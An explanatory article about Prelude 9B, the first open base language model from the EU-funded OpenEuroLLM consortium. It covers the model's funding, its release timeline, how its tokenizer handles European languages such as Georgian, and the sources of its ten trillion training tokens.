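# Prelude 9B, the first open language model from OpenEuroLLM

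## Who made Prelude 9B and what kind of model it is

Prelude 9B is a large language model from OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European universities, research institutes, companies and computing centres that is partly funded by the European Union. The consortium released it in early December 2026. The "9B" stands for nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, which makes Prelude small by current standards. Its training text covers about 35 languages, including all official EU languages.

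OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B on December 2, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026), or on December 3, according to Cornelißen's *Prelude 9B* (2026), an article for the German site KIberblick. In its announcement, also titled *Prelude 9B*, the consortium calls the model its "first official" one and puts the release under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the material, even for profit, as long as they keep the licence text and copyright notices. The consortium also released code, training logs, evaluation results and most of the training data with the model.

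The consortium describes Prelude as a dense, text-only base model. "Base model" is the most important term because it rules out using Prelude as a chatbot, which is how most people now expect to use a language model.

### What a base model does

A base model continues text one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, often a whole word or part of one. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which for Prelude has about 262,000 entries. The model then calculates the probability that each entry comes next. If the prompt is "The capital of France is", a well-trained model should give "Paris" a much higher probability than "Lyon", and "Lyon" a much higher one than "seventeen". The program running the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the prompt, and feeds the longer text back in to get the next.

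The model might follow "Paris" with a full stop, then a sentence about the Seine, then one about hotels. Nothing in the procedure marks the point where a person would stop. Generation ends when it reaches a length limit or the model predicts the end-of-document marker.

With each saved version of Prelude, OpenEuroLLM published the model's continuations of four unfinished sentences, generated by always choosing the most probable next token. One is about the capital of France, and the other three begin "The opposite of hot is", "Water boils at a temperature of" and "Once upon a time". Each prompt exists in 36 languages, so every version comes with 144 short samples. The fairy-tale prompt uses a language's own traditional opening where it has one. The samples show whether the model produces coherent text at all, but the consortium does not treat them as a measure of quality.

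If someone instead types the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with the answer. It may also continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because many web pages list quiz questions one after another. Both are reasonable guesses about how a document continues, and the model hasn't been trained to favor the helpful one. Users can improve their chances of getting an answer by writing the prompt as the start of a text that the answer would naturally continue.

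The model learns to predict text in pretraining, the long first stage of training. The training program has the network predict each token in a real text from the ones before it, then compares the predictions with the actual tokens. The error on each token, called the loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the correct token. The loss is about 0.69 when *p* is one half, and about 12.5 when the network gives all 262,000 vocabulary entries equal probability. The program then changes all the parameters slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats the process with the next batch of text. Prelude's pretraining covered about ten trillion tokens. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers, since the text supplies the correct tokens. The parameters come to encode grammar, facts and some arithmetic because these improve the predictions.

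Prelude has exactly 9,094,607,872 parameters. These parameters, also called weights, make up most of the model's download. At two bytes each, they take up about 18 gigabytes, so one recent graphics card with enough memory is sufficient to try Prelude, as Cornelißen points out.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one point in training. OpenEuroLLM labelled Prelude's checkpoints by training step. The one from step 124,800, for example, was saved after about 1.05 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth of the way through training. Anyone can run it and the finished model on the same input and compare the results.

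"Dense" means that the network uses practically all its parameters for every token. The usual alternative is a mixture of experts, which uses only some parts of the network for each token, so a model can have many parameters without needing much computing to run. EuroLLM, a different European project, has announced a mixture-of-experts model with 2.6 billion parameters, of which 600 million are active at a time. A dense model's parameter count indicates both its file size and the amount of computing it needs per token, which makes it simpler to compare with other dense models. "Text-only" means that Prelude takes in and produces text, and can't handle images or sound.

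Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of requests with good responses, and often also on judgements about which of two responses is better. They usually also teach it to refuse dangerous requests at this stage. Prelude has had no post-training, and OpenEuroLLM warns against deploying it as a chatbot in this state. A version with post-training is due within weeks of the release. For now, Prelude is best suited to researchers and to developers who want to do the further training themselves.

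### The consortium and its money

Jan Hajič, a computational linguist at Charles University in Prague, coordinates OpenEuroLLM. The co-lead is AMD Silo AI, a Finnish AI laboratory that the American chipmaker AMD bought in 2024, represented at the launch by Peter Sarlin. In its launch notice, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, itself a partner, listed the members in three groups:

- **Universities and research organisations (11):** Charles University, the Alliance for Language Technologies, Eindhoven University of Technology, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Fraunhofer IAIS, Research Center Jülich, Lindholmen Science Park (AI Sweden), and the universities of Helsinki, Oslo, Turku and Tübingen.
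- **Companies (5):** AMD Silo AI, Aleph Alpha Research, ellamind, LightOn and Prompsit.
- **Supercomputing centres (4):** the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Cineca in Italy, CSC in Finland and SURF in the Netherlands.

The supercomputing centres belong to EuroHPC, the programme through which the EU and its member states buy and share large computers. Their membership is useful because few universities own a computer that could train a model of Prelude's size. Cineca runs Leonardo, the computer used to train Prelude.

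The project has a budget of €37.4 million. The Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, provides €20.6 million of this, according to the European Commission statement reprinted in AIwire's *OpenEuroLLM Awarded STEP Seal for Advancing Multilingual AI in Europe* (2025). That is 55 percent of the budget, and the partners have to find the rest elsewhere. The Czech education ministry and other national agencies supply some of it. Sedlák's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma* puts the budget at around 860 million crowns, most of it from grants.

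The €37.4 million covers three years of work by 20 organisations on data, software, evaluation and several models, so it is not the price of Prelude alone. It also does not seem to include computing time, the largest cost of training a model. *OpenEuroLLM* (Hajič, 2025), a set of slides for a meeting in Poznań, lists computing time as an extra on top of the funding for OpenEuroLLM and its sister projects. The consortium applies separately for hours on EuroHPC machines.

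In February 2025, the EU also gave the project its STEP (Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform) Seal, a mark of quality meant to help projects win more EU funding and attract investors. OpenEuroLLM was the first Digital Europe Programme project to receive one.

In return the consortium promised a family of open models for companies and public services, covering the official languages of the EU and those of countries expected to join. Hajič set the target at 32 or more languages and wanted the models open "in full", with training data that outsiders can inspect.

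### A different project called EuroLLM

EuroLLM, which has announced the mixture-of-experts model mentioned above, is a separate project from OpenEuroLLM, and no organisation belongs to both. They are easy to confuse because their names differ only by the word "Open", both build open models for European languages on EuroHPC machines, and each has a model of about nine billion parameters trained on text in 35 languages.

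| | OpenEuroLLM | EuroLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 20 organisations, with Charles University as coordinator | 8 organisations, among them Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, the University of Edinburgh and the translation company Unbabel |
| Main EU funding | Digital Europe Programme | Horizon Europe and the European Research Council |
| Model with about 9 billion parameters | Prelude 9B | EuroLLM-9B |
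| Training text of that model | about 10 trillion tokens | over 4 trillion tokens |
| Instruction-tuned version | announced | available |
| Other main models | a 32B model to follow | EuroLLM-1.7B and EuroLLM-22B |

EuroLLM released its largest model in December 2025, a year before Prelude. That model was trained on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, and the University of Edinburgh described it as fully open. Sedlák's headline for Prelude, which translates as "Europe has its own AI model", would also have been accurate for the EuroLLM release. Prelude is the OpenEuroLLM consortium's first official model, but other European models with published weights existed before it.

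OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM have nearly the same motives. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on that model, starts from the complaint that fully open models tend to favour English and a few other languages with plenty of data, and so serve many European languages poorly. Hajič named EuroLLM as one of the groups OpenEuroLLM cooperates with informally, and the two later built a multilingual set of synthetic training text for languages with too little online text. They seem to be more collaborators than rivals, though users choosing a model of this size will still compare their models.

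### From the first grants to the December release

Work on OpenEuroLLM began on 1 February 2025. At first the partners had only some computing time from earlier projects. They then received two grants, which Hajič reported that June. One provided 3 million GPU hours on Leonardo for May to November 2025, and the other provided 1.5 million on LUMI, a Finnish machine, for the first training runs. GPUs are the processors that do most of the computation in training a model. Three million hours would be enough to run 1,024 GPUs, the number later used to train Prelude, for about four months.

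*Communication, Dissemination and Exploitation Strategy* (Ramírez Sánchez, 2025), an official project document from the same summer, scheduled the first models for month 18 of the project, July 2026, and the final ones for month 36, January 2028. It also listed three kinds of model: reference models for experiments, pretrained models with their intermediate checkpoints, and post-trained models to test how usable the pretrained ones are. The plan therefore included a base model with its checkpoints from early on, as well as the release order the consortium is now following.

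Before Prelude 9B, the consortium worked with HPLT, another European project on language data, to release reference models for a range of languages, each with two billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. It also trained models of the same size on four trillion tokens to find out how much of each language a training set should contain. Models this small take little enough compute to retrain with one thing changed, unlike a full-sized model.

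On 6 March 2026, OpenEuroLLM said in *First year progress and next steps* that it was looking to release an 8B model "by next summer", with a larger one to follow. It had by then secured time on four large EuroHPC machines for the rest of the project, but Hajič was still worried about "securing more compute for creating the final models". The 8B model very likely became Prelude, at a slightly larger size.

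Prelude 9B is described as OpenEuroLLM's "first official model", but the consortium had been putting models online for months. In May 2026 its account on Hugging Face, the site where most developers share models, already held 20 models, most of them experiments. Two of these experiments were labelled as having nine billion parameters and differed in their mix of training data. Prelude itself was partly public well before December. By 22 July anyone could download checkpoints from the unfinished run, though the place reserved for the final model was still empty. The consortium also calls the finished model "experimental" on its project page, which is also titled OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*.

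Despite the December release, there is no good basis for saying that OpenEuroLLM missed its official deadline. The project's official list of results, *OELLM's Deliverables*, has an entry called "First models" for 31 July 2026, which it defines as an initial release of tokenizers and model weights. The entry does not require a completed training run, and the checkpoints that were public nine days earlier included both weights and tokenizer files, so the consortium could have delivered this release without a finished Prelude. It is unclear whether it formally handed anything over on that date.

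In March 2026, the consortium planned to have the finished model "next summer", which most probably meant the summer of that year. On that reading, the model came a few months later than hoped. The plan was a statement of intent with no penalty for missing it, and delays of this length are common in large training runs. The next official deadline for models is 31 January 2028, when the final ones are due.

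## How the tokenizer splits European languages

Prelude's network works with numbers, so the tokenizer numbers each entry in its vocabulary, converts text into a list of those numbers, and converts the model's output back into text. The network learns separate parameters for every entry, so developers can't easily change the vocabulary once training has begun. OpenEuroLLM trained its own tokenizer for European languages and later built a second version that gives very different results for a few languages.

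### Merging pairs of characters

Both versions use byte-pair encoding, a method that starts from single characters and keeps joining the pair that occurs most often. Suppose the training text contains only "hand" (five times), "land" (four times), "island" (three times) and "man" (twice). The starting vocabulary is the eight letters in these words.

1. The most common pair is "a" followed by "n", with 14 occurrences. The program adds "an" to the vocabulary and treats it as one unit from then on.
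2. "An" followed by "d" now leads with 12 occurrences, so "and" becomes an entry.
3. "L" followed by "and" occurs seven times, four in "land" and three in "island", which gives "land".
4. "H" followed by "and" occurs five times, which gives "hand".

The vocabulary now has 12 entries. "Hand" and "land" are single tokens, "man" is two (m + an) and "island" is three (i + s + land). To split new text, the tokenizer starts from the letters and applies the same merges in the same order. For example, it splits "sand", which never occurred in the training text, into s + and.

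OpenEuroLLM continued this process until the vocabulary had 262,144 (2^18) entries. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. The splits depend only on frequency, so the pieces don't always match stems and endings.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on the text used for counting. About 70 percent of that text was English for both versions. For version 2, OpenEuroLLM divided roughly 18 percent equally among 35 other languages, about half a percent each, and the rest was code and mathematics. As a result, the vocabulary contains far more English words than words from any other language.

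### Spelling unfamiliar characters in bytes

Unicode, the standard list of the world's characters, has more than 150,000 entries, and most of them almost never appear in European text. OpenEuroLLM set the tokenizer's starting alphabet to cover 99.95 percent of the characters in its training text. The tokenizer represents any other character as a series of bytes, a method called byte fallback.

Computers store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Greek or Cyrillic letter two, and a Georgian letter three. The tokenizer has an entry for each of the 256 possible bytes, so it can represent any character. The first letter of the Georgian alphabet, ა, becomes three tokens, one for each of the bytes 225, 131 and 144.

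The model can convert these bytes back exactly, so no information is lost, but the text takes up many more tokens. The Georgian name of Tbilisi, თბილისი, has seven letters and would take 21 tokens. The model also has to predict all three bytes correctly to write one Georgian letter.

### Tokens per word

Fertility is the average number of tokens per word:

fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

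In the example above, the 14 words take 60 tokens as single letters and 22 after the four merges, so fertility falls from 4.29 to 1.57 tokens per word. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026), a comparison of 24 tokenizers, counts anything between two spaces as a word. A fertility of 1 means that every word is a single token, and *TokLens* treats values above 2 as heavy fragmentation.

Fertility affects cost because the model does calculations for every token. If a language needs twice as many tokens for the same text, the computing bill at least doubles. Companies that sell access to models also usually charge by the token. Chiu cites a 2023 finding by Ahia and colleagues that the same service can cost 2 to 15 times as much in other languages as in English.

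Fertility also affects how much text the model can use at once. A context of *C* tokens holds about *C* ÷ *F* words, where *F* is the fertility. At a fertility of 2, a context of 4,096 tokens holds 2,048 words.

Comparing fertility between languages can be misleading. The Finnish word "talossani" means "in my house", so splitting it into three tokens uses no more tokens than keeping the three English words whole. Comparing two tokenizers on the same text in the same language is safer. The kind of text also affects fertility. The half-size variant of version 1 averaged 1.66 tokens per English word on Wikipedia articles but 1.29 on the sentences in the next test.

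### Version 1, version 2 and Georgian

OpenEuroLLM compared the two versions of its tokenizer on 200 sentences in each of 36 languages from FLORES-200, a collection of sentences translated into about 200 languages. Version 2 averaged 1.79 tokens per word, about a quarter fewer than version 1's 2.43, but the results look different for individual languages.

| Language | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change |
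|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.24 | 1.21 | −2% |
| French | 1.60 | 1.53 | −4% |
| Finnish | 2.42 | 2.30 | −5% |
| Italian | 1.35 | 1.51 | +12% |
| German | 1.48 | 1.68 | +14% |
| Czech | 1.55 | 1.79 | +15% |
| Polish | 1.74 | 1.90 | +9% |
| Albanian | 2.26 | 1.59 | −30% |
| Latvian | 3.01 | 1.94 | −36% |
| Georgian | 22.93 | 2.83 | −88% |
| Average of all 36 | 2.43 | 1.79 | −26% |
| Average without Georgian | 1.85 | 1.76 | −5% |

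Georgian alone accounts for about 87 percent of the difference between the two averages. Without Georgian, Latvian and Albanian, the averages are nearly equal, at 1.80 and 1.76.

Georgian comes out at 22.93 tokens per word because it is missing from the 38 languages that OpenEuroLLM listed for version 1, which include Luxembourgish, Russian and Welsh. With little or no Georgian in the text used for counting, the alphabet had no Georgian letters, so the tokenizer fell back on bytes. At three bytes per letter, words of seven or eight letters should produce about that many tokens. The half-size vocabulary gave exactly the same figure, which makes sense if neither vocabulary contains any Georgian.

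For version 2, the developers replaced the program's hard-coded language list with one read from the project's data catalogue. This added Georgian and removed the three languages missing from the catalogue.

Latvian is harder to explain because it was on the first list. Some languages, including Latvian and Albanian, appear under more than one code in the project's data, so the first program may have missed part of their text. This is only a guess, and Estonian, which also has more than one code, improved by just 5 percent.

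Version 2 is worse for seven of the 36 languages: Bulgarian, Czech, German, Italian, Macedonian, Polish and Slovak. OpenEuroLLM reports that 30 improved, but its own figures show 29. It describes the losses as small, but German, Italian and Polish are among the most widely spoken languages in the EU, and an average that gives Maltese the same weight as German does not account for the number of speakers.

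The consortium attributes these losses to the vocabulary it set aside for code and for runs of spaces. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same change should have hurt French and Spanish, but both improved. A different balance of languages in the training text seems a more likely cause. Dropping Russian, for example, could have removed some word pieces that Bulgarian and Macedonian share with it.

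In an earlier OpenEuroLLM test on Wikipedia articles in 38 European languages, version 1 averaged 2.12 tokens per word, the best of nine tokenizers, ahead of the one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS at 2.26. On FLORES it came seventh of 11. The two tests used different texts and languages. The Wikipedia test used version 1's own list of languages, so it could not show that one was missing.

Version 2's lead also depends on the mix of text in the test. OpenEuroLLM ranks it first of 11 on a larger set that adds Python code, mathematics, chats and PDF documents, but 7,200 of the set's 8,600 samples are the FLORES sentences. If the five kinds of text count equally, GPT-OSS comes first with 1.98 tokens per word and version 2 second with 2.14. Version 2 is the better choice for multilingual prose, but it needs 3.24 tokens per word of Python, against 2.60 for Meta's Llama 3.1.

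The developers added 45 tokens for runs of spaces, tabs and line breaks to improve how the tokenizer handles code. Version 2 can represent an eight-space indent as one token, while version 1 needs four to eight. Even so, the average for Python fell by less than 3 percent from 3.33 in version 1.

### The version inside Prelude

Prelude very probably uses version 1 of the tokenizer, the one without Georgian. OpenEuroLLM mentions a "256k" tokenizer in its release announcement but doesn't say which version, and both versions include a tokenizer of that size. The best evidence is a small error in version 1.

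Training programs need a padding token to fill out short texts when they process several at once. Token numbers start at 0, so a vocabulary of 262,144 entries ends at number 262,143. In version 1, the developers added the padding token afterwards as number 262,144, which brought the total to 262,145 entries. They fixed this in version 2 by giving padding the number 3, inside the normal range.

In July 2026, OpenEuroLLM listed 262,145 entries for Prelude's checkpoints. This is probably not a typo, because the checkpoints have room for 262,272 entries, which is 262,145 rounded up to the next multiple of 128. Version 2 has 262,144 entries, which is already a multiple of 128 and would have needed no rounding.

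This is still an inference, because adding a single token to version 2 would give the same total. But the developers are unlikely to have replaced the tokenizer after July, since the parameters they had already trained were tied to particular vocabulary entries. Loading the finished model's tokenizer and checking the ID of its padding token would settle the matter.

If Prelude uses version 1 of the tokenizer, the 4,096-token context used for most of its training would hold about 3,300 English words but fewer than 180 Georgian ones. OpenEuroLLM later extended the context to about 262,000 tokens, enough for some 211,000 English words or 11,400 Georgian ones with the same version. With version 2, the original 4,096 tokens would hold about 1,450 Georgian words.

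The gap also makes token counts a poor way to compare how much text each language has. Under version 1, a million tokens contain about 800,000 words of English but only about 44,000 of Georgian, so measuring shares of the training data in tokens makes Prelude's Georgian text look far larger than it is. The model can still learn from this text, since other researchers have built models that read only bytes, but it has less text to learn from and needs more tokens for each word.

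Version 1 splits German, Czech, Italian and Polish text into fewer tokens than version 2. Czech text takes about 13 percent fewer.

### The cost of 262,000 entries

A larger vocabulary keeps more words whole, but each entry needs its own parameters, and vocabulary parameters make up almost a quarter of Prelude's total. Extra entries also add computation to every prediction, and rare ones appear so seldom in training that the model has few chances to learn how to use them. EuroLLM chose 128,000 entries for its own 9B model.

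OpenEuroLLM also made a half-size variant of each version, with 131,072 entries, which can be used to estimate the benefit of the larger vocabulary. With version 1, the smaller vocabulary needs 4 percent more tokens for English, 11 percent more for Czech and 17 percent more for Greek. The average increase, excluding Georgian, is about 10 percent. Georgian needs no more tokens because version 1 has no Georgian entries at either size. Version 2 does have them, and OpenEuroLLM found that its smaller vocabulary raised Georgian from 2.83 tokens per word to 3.30.

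Halving the vocabulary would cut Prelude's computing per token by about 7 percent, leaving aside the part that grows with the length of the text, but it would also split text into more tokens. Overall, processing the same text would take around 3 percent less computing in English, about 4 percent more in Czech and almost 10 percent more in Greek. About 80 percent of Prelude's training text is English, code or mathematics, so the large vocabulary probably saved little or no computing during training. It mainly benefits people who use the model in other languages, because their output takes less computing and more of their text fits into the context.

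### Whether fewer tokens make a better model

Lower fertility saves computing but doesn't necessarily improve the model's answers, and for English the evidence suggests it makes little difference. Chiu compared 22 models on six English benchmarks and found no significant link between any measure of the tokenizer and the scores. The strongest correlation, between average fertility and a difficult exam called MMLU-Pro, was −0.38, and it shrank to −0.26 after adjusting for model size. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 251,000 vocabulary entries, averaged 3.8 points on these benchmarks, compared with 8.8 for Llama 2, a model of about the same size with only 32,000 entries.

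The results for other languages are more favorable to good tokenizers. On a multilingual version of the exam, Chiu found that models scored higher in languages where the tokenizer kept more words whole. The Qwen2.5 models allow a cleaner comparison because they differ in size but share a tokenizer. Their scores rose fastest with model size in the languages where the tokenizer kept the most words whole, with a correlation of 0.91.

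Neither result proves that the tokenizer caused the difference. A language with many whole words in the vocabulary usually also has plenty of training text, which improves scores by itself. Chiu acknowledges this and describes all the findings as correlations. To separate the two causes, researchers have to train models that differ only in their tokenizers.

Two groups of models now exist for that purpose. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 in 2025, and *Tokenizer ablations* (Meister, 2026) released 220 that use 94 different tokenizers. Within each training setup, Meister's models were trained on the same documents in the same order. Meister published the scores with the models, so others can check whether fertility predicts them. Like OpenEuroLLM, Meister evidently found serious tokenizer errors late, and had to withhold some models as a result. One group of tokenizers deleted line breaks,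 and another split the combined characters of Bengali, Thai and Arabic.

In one small test, described in *oellm 9b 256k sft*, birgermoell hid a password in long texts and asked a chat model made from a Prelude checkpoint to repeat it. The model succeeded in all 40 cases where the password was made of ordinary words. In texts of up to about 8,000 tokens, it repeated only 11 of 25 random codes of letters and digits, which the tokenizer breaks into very small pieces. This splitting may have contributed to the errors, but it can't be the only cause, because the model copied all 15 codes in much longer texts.

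Comparable evidence for Georgian would require two copies of Prelude that differ only in their tokenizer, and OpenEuroLLM hasn't released such a pair. The multilingual results make a penalty likely, and Georgian's fertility of 22.93 is far outside the range of most European languages.

Developers who want to use Prelude in Georgian could replace its tokenizer and train the model further. *Efficient Low-Resource Language Models Using Tokenizer Transfer* (Gren and Kurfalı, 2026) tests, in six languages, two ways of moving a trained model to a new tokenizer without repeating the full training. The consortium built version 2 of the tokenizer for its "flagship models", so the planned 32B model may well start with a vocabulary that includes Georgian.

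## Where the ten trillion training tokens came from

OpenEuroLLM built Prelude's training text from nine collections, most of which other groups had already published. The release announcement lists them without token counts, and the project page points to a separate repository for the breakdown by source and language. A collection's size is only a rough guide to its share of the training text, since developers can sample it or repeat its best parts.

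| Collection | Publisher | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | DataComp-LM research group | English web pages |
| Nemotron-CC | Nvidia | English web pages and synthetic rewrites of them |
| FinePDFs | Hugging Face | PDF documents from the web |
| HPLT 3.0 | HPLT | Web pages in almost 200 languages |
| MultiSynt/MT | OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM | Machine translations of English web pages |
| StarCoder | BigCode | Program code |
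| Olmo-mix | Allen Institute for AI | Academic and reference text |
| MegaMath | LLM360 | Mathematical web pages, code and synthetic text |
| FineMath | Hugging Face | Mathematical web pages |

Olmo-mix includes DCLM and StarCoder, but OpenEuroLLM lists them separately, so Olmo-mix mainly adds academic papers and reference works such as Wikipedia. FinePDFs adds reports, theses and official documents that collections of ordinary web pages miss.

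### The data catalogue

The consortium keeps candidate training text in the shared OpenEuroLLM Training Data Catalogue. A single collection can take up tens of terabytes, and research groups on the same supercomputer often store separate copies. The catalogue instead provides one copy that every user of the machine can read. In July 2025 it held five collections on LUMI, about 110 terabytes of compressed text (Oepen, Bañón and colleagues, 2025, *Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets*).

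A collection can enter the catalogue only if it is open to the public, has clear terms of use and doesn't forbid changes or the training of language models. The consortium doesn't necessarily consider a listed collection legally or technically suitable for its own models. Of the first five collections in the catalogue, the announced list for Prelude includes Nemotron-CC and a newer version of HPLT, but not the widely used web collections FineWeb, FineWeb 2 and MADLAD-400.

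The catalogue also showed how little text some languages have. For each language, Oepen and colleagues took the highest token count they found in any one collection. English had 17 trillion tokens, about 27,000 times as many as Maltese. Eight other languages had more than 100 billion each, while Irish and Maltese each had less than one billion.

### From a web page to a training sequence

Suppose a German town posts a notice on its website about registering a new address. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, stores the notice as HTML, the code browsers use to build a page. The non-profit Common Crawl releases a new batch of saved pages about once a month. Each batch contains roughly 100 million German documents, or 50 billion tokens, according to Hartel and Dürr's *Sauerkraut, Not Burgers*. The paper describes how Aleph Alpha, a German company whose research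 arm belongs to OpenEuroLLM, prepares text for its own models.

An extraction program separates the notice from the menus and advertisements around it. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) used the open-source program Trafilatura and tuned it to favour clean text over speed and completeness. Some of the surrounding text usually remains. Hartel and Dürr reproduce a page about an EU research project in which "Skip to main content" and a row of language codes come before the first real sentence.

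Next, a classifier identifies the language. The classifier for HPLT 3.0 ignores capital letters, digits and punctuation, which makes it less sensitive to irregular spelling. It rarely mislabels German, but it is less reliable for languages that look nearly the same in writing. After checking a sample, the researchers estimated that 66 to 75 percent of the documents it had labelled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian.

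The town may leave its notice online for years, so later crawls save it again. In the catalogue report, Oepen and colleagues found that about half of FineWeb's English documents from one 2016 crawl also appeared in a 2015 crawl. Duplicates use up training time and give some texts more weight than the developers intended. Hartel and Dürr cite earlier research by Muennighoff and colleagues in which repeating the same data stopped helping after about four passes.

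Removing identical files is easy, but two copies of the notice may differ in a date or a footer. To find near-duplicates, HPLT and many other projects use MinHash. The program breaks each document into short overlapping sequences of words and applies a hash function, a formula that turns each sequence into a seemingly random number. It then keeps only the smallest number. If *A* and *B* are the sets of sequences in two documents, the chance that their smallest numbers match is

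P(match) = |*A* ∩ *B*| ÷ |*A* ∪ *B*|

or the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in both together. If two versions of the notice share 90 of 100 sequences, they will match under about 90 percent of hash functions. By using many hash functions, the program can estimate how similar two documents are from a short list of numbers, without comparing the full texts.

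HPLT 3.0 applies this method across all its crawls for every language except English, Russian and Chinese, which have too much text for this to be practical. HPLT 2.0 was checked for duplicates only within each crawl or year. The average share of unique text segments rose from 52 percent in HPLT 2.0 to 73 percent in HPLT 3.0.

Quality filters then remove spam, word lists and other text of little use. Many of their rules were written for English and work badly for other languages. One common rule rejects documents whose average word length is outside 3 to 10 characters. Hartel and Dürr give the example of a German notice about address registration, which averages 11.7 characters per word, while its English translation averages 5.7. Wider limits keep about 300,000 more German documents per crawl. Another rule requires at least two words from a short list of common ones, such as "the" and "of".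 This rule rejected more than 87 percent of the German documents that reached it when it used the English list, but only 0.6 percent when it used a German one.

HPLT gives each document a quality score based on features such as its length, unusual characters and whether its parts are in the same language. Developers can then choose how strictly to filter by this score.

Finally, the tokenizer converts the remaining text into tokens, and a packing program arranges them in sequences of equal length. The usual method is to join documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cut the result at a fixed interval. For most of Prelude's training, this interval was 4,096 tokens. Ten trillion tokens fill about 2.4 billion sequences of that length. Non-English documents in HPLT 3.0 average about 1,200 tokens, as counted by Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer, so the notice would typically share its sequence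 with two or three unrelated documents.

### English web pages, code and mathematics

DCLM and Nemotron-CC, the two collections of English web text, both use classifiers to select the best pages from Common Crawl. *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* (Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues, 2025) compared them with six other collections by training small models on each with the same procedure. After one trillion tokens, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC averaged 0.66 on 11 English tests, compared with 0.57 for DCLM and 0.56 for FineWeb-Edu.

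Most of Nemotron-CC's lead over DCLM comes from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, on which the DCLM model did no better than random guessing. Without these two, the averages are 0.68 for Nemotron-CC and 0.65 for DCLM. Nezhurina and colleagues point out that Nemotron-CC contains a lot of synthetic instruction-style text, which helps a model handle multiple-choice questions. DCLM was better on LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Using both collections therefore seems reasonable, although the same web page can appear in each.

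StarCoder's code comes from public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. MegaMath and FineMath exist partly because ordinary text extraction damages formulas. Their makers extracted the text again from the original web pages, using tools that keep the mathematics intact.

### HPLT 3.0

HPLT 3.0 supplies mostly native web text, meaning text that people originally wrote in a given language. HPLT (High-Performance Language Technologies) is an academic consortium that the EU funded from 2022 to 2025. Its researchers started with 7.2 petabytes of saved web pages. About 3.3 petabytes came from Internet Archive crawls between 2012 and 2020, and the rest from 57 Common Crawl batches between 2014 and 2025.

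Extraction and filtering left 29 billion documents with about 30 trillion tokens. Of these tokens, 16 trillion are in English and 13 trillion are in other languages. By comparison, FineWeb 2 has 4.9 trillion non-English tokens and HPLT 2.0 has 7.2 trillion.

Fluent speakers of 23 languages read random samples averaging 348 documents per language. Pornography made up less than 2 percent of the text in most languages. Readers found leftover menus, cut-off sentences and other unnatural text in 0 to 3 percent of German documents, 31 to 37 percent of Greek ones and 42 to 52 percent of Croatian ones. Part of this variation comes from differences between readers. One Czech reader marked 34 percent of documents as unnatural and another only 1 percent, so small differences between languages mean little.

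In the sample's larger European languages, text that tries to sell or persuade is about as common as news and other narrative, or more common. Wikipedia makes up a smaller share than in HPLT 2.0 because the new version removes duplicates across crawls. But phrases from betting and adult sites are more prominent in some languages.

Oepen and colleagues trained small models in nine languages to compare HPLT 3.0 with its predecessor and with FineWeb and MADLAD-400. They looked for tests on which scores rose steadily during training and ended well above chance. They report evidence that training on documents rated higher in quality can improve a model.

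Prelude's developers could be selective about text in many languages. HPLT 3.0 has about 4.2 trillion tokens in Prelude's non-English languages, roughly twice as many as the model used in training. Most of this surplus is in large languages such as Spanish, German and French. HPLT 3.0 has only about one billion tokens each for Irish and Maltese, and strict filtering would leave even fewer.

### How MultiSynt/MT translated the web

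OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM built MultiSynt/MT to fill these gaps. The original plan, OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt*, was to use the 2025 grant of computing time on Leonardo to produce and test at least one trillion synthetic tokens. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) describes almost five times that many, about 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages.

The team began with a random sample of 155 million English documents, about 100 billion tokens, from the highest quality level of Nemotron-CC, excluding its synthetic text. To choose a translation system, they asked one native speaker of each of seven languages to rate ten documents translated by six systems, without being told which system was which. Tower+, a language model specialised in translation, came first in all seven languages. Czech and Finnish translations received the lowest ratings for every system.

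Tower+ took too much compute to use everywhere and did not cover every language. Its 9-billion-parameter version translated the sample into 16 languages, and its 72-billion-parameter version translated it into five of those. Together they used about 3.1 million GPU hours, roughly the whole grant, to produce 2.2 trillion tokens. The team also ran OPUS-MT and HPLT-MT, whose models have only 75 to 230 million parameters each, for all 36 languages. The 4.8 trillion figure includes only the output of these small models. Adding the Tower+ translations brings the total to 7.1 trillion.

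The small models translate a few sentences at a time without the rest of the document as context, which could cause errors when the meaning depends on earlier text. In German, for example, the right word for "it" depends on the gender of a noun that may have appeared a paragraph earlier. Twenty languages, including Irish, Maltese and Georgian, have translations only from these small models, so the languages that most need translated text tend to get the weaker translations.

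| Language | HPLT 3.0 (billion tokens) | MultiSynt/MT (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 1.0 | 178.4 |
| Irish | 1.1 | 167.0 |
| Georgian | 7.5 | 172.0 |
| Latvian | 17.2 | 154.2 |
| Finnish | 73.9 | 140.1 |
| Czech | 126.2 | 128.4 |
| Polish | 270.1 | 126.8 |
| French | 585.0 | 115.0 |
| German | 609.3 | 112.1 |
| Spanish | 659.0 | 104.3 |
| All 36 languages | 4,245.0 | 4,833.1 |

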